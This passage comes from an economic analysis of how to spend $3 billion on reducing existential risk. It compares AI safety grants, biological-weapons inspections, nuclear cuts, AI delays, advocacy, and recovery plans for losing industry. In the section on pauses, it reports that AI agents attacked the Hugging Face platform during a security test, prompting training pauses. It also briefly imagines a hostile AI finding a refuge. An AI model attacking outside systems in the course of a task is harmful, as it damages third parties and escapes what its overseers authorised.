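The next table compares $3 billion with these estimates. Jones's percentages are converted at American GDP of $31 trillion.

| Estimate | Amount | $3 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling rule, superforecasters' odds | $43 billion in total | 7% |
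| Doubling rule, Ord's odds | $900 billion in total | 0.3% |
| Sum that Jones calls straightforward to justify | $100 billion a year | 3% of one year |
| Jones, 1% of GDP | $310 billion a year | 1% of one year |
| Jones, average of the simulations | $2.5 trillion a year | 0.1% of one year |
| Jones, baseline | $4.9 trillion a year | 0.06% of one year |

Spending far less than the optimal amount can still be very cost-effective, because the best opportunities are usually funded first. Under the doubling rule, if other donors spend $5 billion, each dollar of another $3 billion returns about $6 using the superforecasters' odds and about $160 using Ord's. At the optimal budget, by definition, the last dollar returns $1. A donor with $3 billion therefore doesn't need to know whether the optimal total is $43 billion or $900 billion, as long as the projects they can fund are good.

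Jones's curve has no such cheap early projects. In his baseline, the first basis point costs about $830 billion, whereas Habryka estimates $1 billion. Removing a basis point is worth $340 billion to Americans at $10 million per life. At Jones's price, $3 billion would remove less than 0.004 basis points, worth about $1.2 billion, which is less than the amount spent. The judgement-based estimates suggest a few very good projects followed by many poor ones, and Jones's curve is too simple to allow for that. His model's best budget of zero is therefore not a reason to reject a particular $3 billion programme.

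For the same reason, a model's huge optimal budget does not show that anyone could spend the money well. Impatient_Longtermist's claim that AI safety is underfunded more than a thousandfold relies on Jones's optimum, and a commenter rightly asked how much risk reduction the model assumes per dollar. Jones bases this on an assumption about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, and nobody has ever spent a thousandth of that amount on AI safety.

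The field recently had about 1,100 researchers. At $200,000 each, $310 billion would pay for about 1.5 million for a year. Jones ended his slides by asking which strategies would work, and suggested slowing down, building narrower systems and taxing AI chips. Only some of these require a large budget.

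## Other ways of reducing the same risks: regulation, delay, treaties and recovery

Besides funding research, governments can reduce existential risk by requiring laboratories to take precautions, agreeing to give up weapons, or delaying a dangerous technology. These measures may cost governments very little money, but they require someone to give up profits, growth or military power. Preparing to recover from a disaster does require spending, but the best-studied proposal would cost less than 2% of $3 billion.

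### Counting costs outside the budget

To compare a law with a grant, we need to know how much risk each removes, what it costs in public or charitable money, what benefits people give up, who bears those costs, how likely anyone is to adopt it, and whether it makes other measures more or less useful. The cost per basis point then has two parts:

full cost per basis point = (outlay + benefits forgone) / basis points removed

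Suppose a safety rule for biology laboratories costs $50 million a year to enforce, and compliance and delayed products cost another $1 billion a year. Over ten years the rule removes two basis points of risk. If only enforcement is counted, the rule costs $250 million per basis point, a quarter of Habryka's estimate for direct grants. With compliance and delays included, it costs $5.25 billion per basis point, about five times his estimate.

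The rule may still be a good one. On the cautious American values, a basis point is worth $64.6 billion, 12 times the full cost. A donor's $3 billion could have bought malaria nets, but the $1 billion a year comes from companies and their customers, who would not have given it to charity, so it is fairer to judge that part of the cost by what those people would pay for their own safety. The comparison with nets matters again if the rule delays, say, a malaria vaccine.

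A campaign with a 10% chance of securing the rule removes 0.2 basis points in expectation. Compliance costs arise only if the campaign succeeds, so a low chance of success raises the full cost per basis point only through the cost of the campaign itself. The chance of success matters a great deal to the donor, who pays for the campaign either way.

### Treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention has 185 member states. Tess Johnson (2024) reports in *For the Good of the Globe* that it has a staff of four and lacks the resources to verify that members comply or to penalise those that don't. There have been several known or suspected violations since 1972.

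A $3 billion endowment could easily pay for inspectors. If it earned 2.6% a year above inflation, it would provide $77 million a year for ever, as much as the chemical weapons body was spending when Millett and Snyder-Beattie made their comparison. But a donor can't give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory. In 2001, after six years of talks, the US government rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

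States also have a reason to let others do the work, because each benefits from a safer world whether or not it contributes. Suppose 20 countries would each gain $1 billion from an inspection system that costs $5 billion. No country would pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays $250 million and has a net gain of $750 million, but each would do better if the other 19 paid.

Some protection works only if everyone takes part. Johnson's example is screening mail orders for DNA, because an attacker needs only one country that doesn't screen. She contrasts this with developing new antibiotics, where it may be best to pool the money in the country most likely to succeed. A $3 billion fund could pay for antibiotic research without anyone's permission. It could also give every DNA supplier free screening software, but it couldn't make unwilling suppliers use it. Partial screening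 would still stop careless attackers.

Nuclear disarmament can save money. Governments spend about $100 billion a year on nuclear weapons, so a 3% cut would free $3 billion a year. The savings would be smaller at first, because dismantling weapons costs money and a smaller arsenal needs many of the same bases and laboratories. Some of the cost can be recovered by selling the uranium as fuel. Between 1993 and 2013, the United States bought Russian uranium equivalent to about 20,000 warheads for use in its power stations.

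Cost per basis point is a misleading measure for anything that saves money. Suppose two treaties each save $30 billion, but one reduces the risk by one basis point and the other by ten. The first costs minus $30 billion per basis point and the second minus $3 billion, so the worse treaty looks better. It is safer to put a dollar value on the risk reduction and add the savings.

A 3% cut saves $30 billion over ten years. By the same calculation, if smaller arsenals weakened deterrence and raised the risk of full-scale war by half a basis point, the harm to Americans alone would be worth $32 billion, which cancels the saving. Whether disarmament makes war more or less likely therefore matters far more than what it does to defence budgets. Donors can pay for experts, unofficial talks and better ways to count warheads, but only the governments that own the weapons can agree to cut them.

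### What a delay costs

Slowing down AI also needs little public money. Its main cost is that the benefits arrive later. Before he modelled safety spending, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, examined when those benefits justify the danger. (Jones published the paper in an economics journal in 2024.)

He supposes that advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as:

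δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop immediately. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

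As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. With a 1% yearly risk, society should stop once v reaches 10. If people value every doubling of consumption equally, v reaches 10 after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as economists more often assume, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

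Jones also considers a one-time risk when people first deploy the system. The next table gives the largest risk worth taking in that case. The last two columns, which are not in his paper but are based on his assumptions, show how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. A higher coefficient of risk aversion means that the value of extra consumption falls faster as people consume more. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate.

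| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk | The same, with longer lives | Risk reduction that justifies a year's delay | The same, with longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

Longer lives make so much difference because an extra year of life, unlike an extra dollar, doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 2, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 20 basis points to be worthwhile if AI only raises incomes, and by about 60 if it also halves the death rate. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1,000 basis points, so these are cuts of 2% and 6%. The superforecasters put AI extinction risk at only 38 basis points, so on their estimate even removing all of it wouldn't justify a year's delay if AI would halve the death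 rate.

In Jones's model, people who care about distant generations are more cautious than others if AI only raises incomes. If AI also halves the death rate, they should accept an existential risk of about 90%, because future generations would live longer too. But the model compares using AI now with never using it. If medicine would halve the death rate by safer means a few decades later, most of the reason for taking that risk disappears.

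Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied his model to pauses. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, the calculation favoured pausing in some cases.

A delay helps only if something makes the technology safer in the meantime, so its value depends on safety spending. Suppose the field has already spent $7.25 billion and spends another $1 billion during a one-year delay. Under the doubling rule and Ord's odds, this reduces the risk by about 10 basis points, less than the 20 needed to justify the delay. If the field spends $4 billion that year instead, the risk falls by 32 basis points and the delay is worthwhile, unless AI would also have made lives much longer. Better laws and lessons from weaker systems could reduce the risk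 further, but the rule doesn't cover them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive. He compares developing AI that far exceeds human ability to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he favours moving quickly to the point where such a system is possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment. A late pause lets researchers study the system itself, but it also comes when companies and armies are most tempted to use it.

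About 60 million people die each year. If AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives, which equals the expected deaths among people now alive from 75 basis points of extinction risk. Even on this extreme assumption, a year's delay benefits people now alive if it removes more than 7.5% of the risk, using Ord's odds. Bostrom adds in the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to study which timing would minimise existential risk but left it out. His conclusion therefore doesn't settle the question for anyone who counts future generations.

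### The argument for going faster

Delay also adds risk, because humanity stays exposed to other dangers while it waits. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, which a safe AI could reduce. On Ord's estimates, the other threats amount to roughly 7 basis points a year. If AI would have ended all of them, a year's delay that removes 10 basis points of AI risk would lower total risk by only about 3. McAleese also warns of a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a pause and makes the next advance in AI more sudden.

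*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a broader case against slowing technology. It assumes that each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. If a dangerous stage has a risk of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years, humanity has about a 10% chance of dying out during it. If technology develops twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is about 5%. Stopping at that stage would be the worst choice, because humanity would face the 0.2% risk every year until catastrophe came.

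This requires a safer stage to exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one because richer societies give up more consumption for safety. They add that the prospect of faster growth justifies more caution now because it makes the future more valuable. In their illustration, the risk today is about 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points (70 basis points).

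On those numbers, reducing existential risk by one basis point takes about 52 days of worldwide progress. The world spends roughly $3 trillion a year on research and development, so $3 billion would pay for about nine hours of it, and a basis point would cost more than $400 billion. General research funding is therefore a poor way to reduce existential risk, but a policy that set back all technology by a year would add about 7 basis points of risk.

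The argument is weaker for AI than for a lasting danger such as nuclear arsenals, because building the first superintelligent system looks more like a single gamble. If an invention carries a fixed risk whenever people make it, making it sooner doesn't change the total risk, and if haste makes each step riskier, speed adds to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on such risks is ambiguous. They also say that their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing about strict regulation sooner. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high.

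A general slowdown of science would give up large benefits. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster progress in biology also brings forward the day when terrorists can design new viruses. Assuming no risk to civilisation itself, he finds that science is still worth speeding up unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, or 12 million at today's population. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament are well below that.

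The answer changes once extinction is included, because the experts' implied yearly extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the experts' forecasts and thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare should not want faster science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But even for those who side with the experts, restricting the small part of biology that makes pathogens more dangerous is a better option than slowing the whole field. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise think supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may lower risk more than changing the pace of everything.

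### Pauses and races

In 2026 some AI companies slowed down, mostly after accidents. OpenAI found that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July. Axios reported in August that the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September until it had better safeguards.

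Nobody has published an estimate of what these pauses cost. If a new model would bring in $20 billion a year, releasing it two weeks late would lose the company about $770 million in revenue. The loss to society could be smaller, because customers can use older models or a rival's. It could also be larger, because many customers get more value from a model than they pay for it. A company that pauses alone also risks losing its lead, which probably deters companies more than losing two weeks of sales.

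In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that OpenAI had promised to do the same. The evaluators were the part of the proposal that a company could adopt without its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said that the United States would not slow down.

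Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, explain why voluntary restraint is hard. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts the total towards speed and raises the risk. Above a certain number of companies, the model predicts that all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources or binding commitments can sometimes help in that case. Grants to the companies would be a gamble, because more resources always speed up the race and may raise or lower the risk.

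An international agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Ord told Wiblin that verification is the main obstacle, but that people dismiss it too quickly. Countries could use chips that report their location, physical inspections, or matched cuts in computing power. He also prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause ends automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides to end it. He expects agreement to become easier if increasingly capable systems make the danger visible. The 2026 pauses fit that expectation, but they lasted weeks and followed incidents that did no lasting damage to humanity, and a first serious accident could be too large to learn from.

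### Persuading governments to spend

A donor may be able to do more by influencing a government than by paying for the work. Suppose $30 million of advocacy raises the chance of a $30 billion safety programme by one percentage point. The expected public spending is $300 million, or $10 for each dollar donated. If the programme removes risk at $1 billion per basis point, it removes 30 basis points, and the campaign is responsible for 1% of that:

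0.01 × 30 = 0.3 basis points

$30 million / 0.3 = $100 million per basis point

Direct grants at $1 billion per basis point would achieve a tenth as much with the same $30 million. The advantage over grants depends on several assumptions, and the next table shows the effect of changing two of them. Its last column includes the expected cost to taxpayers.

| Assumption | Expected basis points from $30 million | Donor's cost per basis point | Cost per basis point including taxpayers |
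|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point more likely, programme as efficient as grants | 0.3 | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| The same, but the programme costs $8 billion per basis point | 0.0375 | $800 million | $8.8 billion |
| A 1% relative increase in a 10% chance | 0.03 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Both changes | 0.00375 | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| Direct grants | 0.03 | $1 billion | $1 billion |

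The $8 billion cost comes from Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumption for their package of government measures. A large public programme may well be less efficient than a donor's best grants, because it has to satisfy more people and pays for less promising work once the best is funded. With that change alone, advocacy is only slightly better than direct grants. If "1% more likely" also means a relative increase, from 10% to 10.1%, advocacy is eight times worse.

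Nobody can measure a change of one percentage point in the chance that a single law passes. Campaigners have an incentive to overestimate it and are likely to remember their successes. The same arithmetic implies that $3 billion of advocacy would make the programme certain, which nobody could guarantee. Opponents may respond with their own campaigns, and a cause that becomes attached to one party can lose the other's support for years. The law might also have passed later anyway, in which case the campaign only made it happen sooner. American private foundations also may not earmark grants for lobbying, although they can pay for research and public education.

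Some of a large budget should still go to advocacy. If a government would pass a cheap and effective rule once someone drafted it well, a few million dollars could achieve more than any research grant. But there are unlikely to be enough such opportunities to spend $3 billion on.

### Preparing to recover

All these measures are meant to prevent a catastrophe. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) study how to survive one. An extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyberattack could cut off electricity over much of the world. A severe pandemic could do the same if too few people came to work to keep power stations running. Factories, fuel supplies and water systems would fail, and stored food would last only a few months.

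Such a disaster is unlikely to kill everyone directly, but civilisation could collapse and not recover, perhaps because people have already used up the easily reached fossil fuels or because the survivors lose essential knowledge. A later natural disaster could kill those who remain.

Protecting the American grid against solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion, and protecting the world's grids about $100 billion. A backup plan for coping if the grid fails would cost $30 million to $50 million. About $5 million of this would buy ten long-range shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, enough for 80% of the world's people to reach a receiver within a day without motor vehicles. The rest would pay for government plans and for tested instructions on how to treat water, make hand tools, and convert cars so that animals can pull them.

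Denkenberger and colleagues compare this plan with further AI safety work once that field has spent $3 billion, the total they expected it to reach. They use two sets of inputs. Model 1 relies mainly on Denkenberger's judgements and a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference talk. Model 2 uses Sandberg's judgements. In both, a computer draws thousands of random values from each input's range. The table shows how many times more cost-effective the plan is than AI safety work on average, followed by the share of simulations in which the plan is more cost-effective.

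| Money spent on the plan | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first dollars | 5,000 times, over 99% | 20 times, 99% |
| Average over the whole plan | 100 times, 95% | 0.2 times, 76% |
| The last dollars | 20 times, 88% | 0.05 times, 50% |

In Model 2 the whole plan usually does more good than AI safety, but on average it does only a fifth as much, because AI safety has a small chance of being extremely effective. As with Sempere's simulations, a funder should go by the average, which here favours AI safety.

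Multiplying the average inputs shows where the models part. Each line gives the yearly chance of losing industry worldwide, the years the plan stays useful, the share of humanity's long-term potential lost, and the share of that loss the plan prevents:

Model 1: 0.3% × 25 × 16% × 40% = 48 basis points for $30 million

Model 2: 0.09% × 20 × 7% × 3% = 0.4 basis points for $50 million

The results differ by a factor of more than 100, and the largest part of the difference comes from the last input, the share of the loss that $30 million would prevent. The audience's answers imply 40%, while Sandberg estimates 3%. His figure seems more reasonable for a few thousand radios and some instructions, and it still gives a respectable $130 million per basis point.

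The 99% confidence in the first dollars is less impressive than it seems, partly because Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the value of another dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent. The field had spent less than $100,000, so that assumption alone makes the first dollars 50 to 70 times as valuable as the average. When they tested the result, AI safety came out ahead only after they set four inputs in Model 2, or seven in Model 1, to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. But they didn't vary the inputs for AI safety, and they acknowledge that errors in the models themselves would reduce their confidence.

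They also have an interest in the answer. Denkenberger helped found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which had done nearly all the earlier work on the plan and could expect to receive some of the money. They reply that two of the four have also published on AI safety and that they sought opinions from outside their field. But a conference audience that has just heard a presentation on the subject is not a very independent check. An estimate by people with no connection to either cause would be worth paying for before anyone spends the full $50 million.

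ALLFED's other main subject is food that people could produce if smoke or volcanic ash blocked sunlight. Using the same model of AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues find these resilient foods about as cost-effective as the plan for losing industry, although in Model 1 the industry plan is about ten times better and in Model 2 it is about ten times worse. Earlier work by Denkenberger estimated that preparing for a 10% fall in world food production would cost $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved, compared with about $5,000 for malaria nets. Storing years of food instead would cost much more and raise prices for people who are already hungry.

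Refuges are the most expensive recovery measure, and their value is harder to estimate. Suppose engineered pandemics and nuclear war together have an 8% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, 5% of such catastrophes would end humanity's prospects without a refuge, and a refuge would save the situation in a tenth of those cases:

0.08 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0004, or 4 basis points

If building the refuge and running it for a century cost $3 billion, each basis point would cost $750 million. These inputs are illustrative, and the 10% may be far too high. Submarines, remote islands and Antarctic stations already isolate some people, so a new refuge would help only if none of those groups could survive and rebuild. A hostile AI might also find the refuge.

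Backup plans could weaken prevention if governments used them as an excuse not to protect the grid. But they might also deter a terrorist who wanted to destroy civilisation and learned that it could recover. Sandberg sets the net effect at zero, and Model 1 allows for 3% either way. Recovery measures mostly complement prevention, since they help only when prevention fails and the same radios would be useful after a solar storm, a war or a pandemic.

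### When money is the limit

The table brings the measures together. The risk reductions depend on the assumptions above, and those for AI use Ord's odds.

| Measure | Risk removed, in basis points | Outlay | Benefits forgone | Who bears the cost | Chance of adoption | Effect on other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants | 25 | $3 billion | Few | Donors | High | Make a delay more useful |
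| Inspections for biological weapons | No good estimate | $77 million a year | Some secrecy | Member states and laboratories | Low | Help enforce other rules on biology |
| Cuts in nuclear arsenals | No good estimate, could be negative | Saves money in time | Perhaps some deterrence | Nuclear states | Low | Reduce the need for recovery plans |
| One-year delay to advanced AI | 10, at $1 billion a year of safety spending | Small | Higher incomes, perhaps longer lives | AI companies, their customers and the sick | Low unless rivals join | Needs safety research |
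| Plan for losing industry | 0.4 to 48 | $30–50 million | Almost none | Donors | High | Adds to prevention |
| Refuge | 4 | $3 billion | Few | Donors | Fairly high | Adds to prevention |

Money is the main limit on work that one group can do alone and that leaves nobody worse off, such as shortwave radios, resilient foods, antibiotic research, respirators and safety experiments on AI systems. The recovery plans are the clearest example, although resilient foods and the plan for a loss of industry would together need only about $100 million.

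A lack of laws or agreements, rather than of money, limits risk reduction when people profit from taking a risk or when one country can undo what the others achieve. Grants will not make an AI company accept a delay that its rivals ignore, or open a weapons laboratory to inspectors. Funding more safety research is at best a partial substitute, since a company racing its rivals may not take the time to use the results.

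Money can still make agreement more likely. Governments are reluctant to sign treaties they can't verify, but a donor could pay engineers to develop ways of verifying them years before any treaty exists, such as chips that report their location or tests that detect a banned pathogen without revealing trade secrets. A donor could also pay lawyers to draft rules in advance. If another accident like the Hugging Face attack makes governments willing to act, they may have only a few months to do so.
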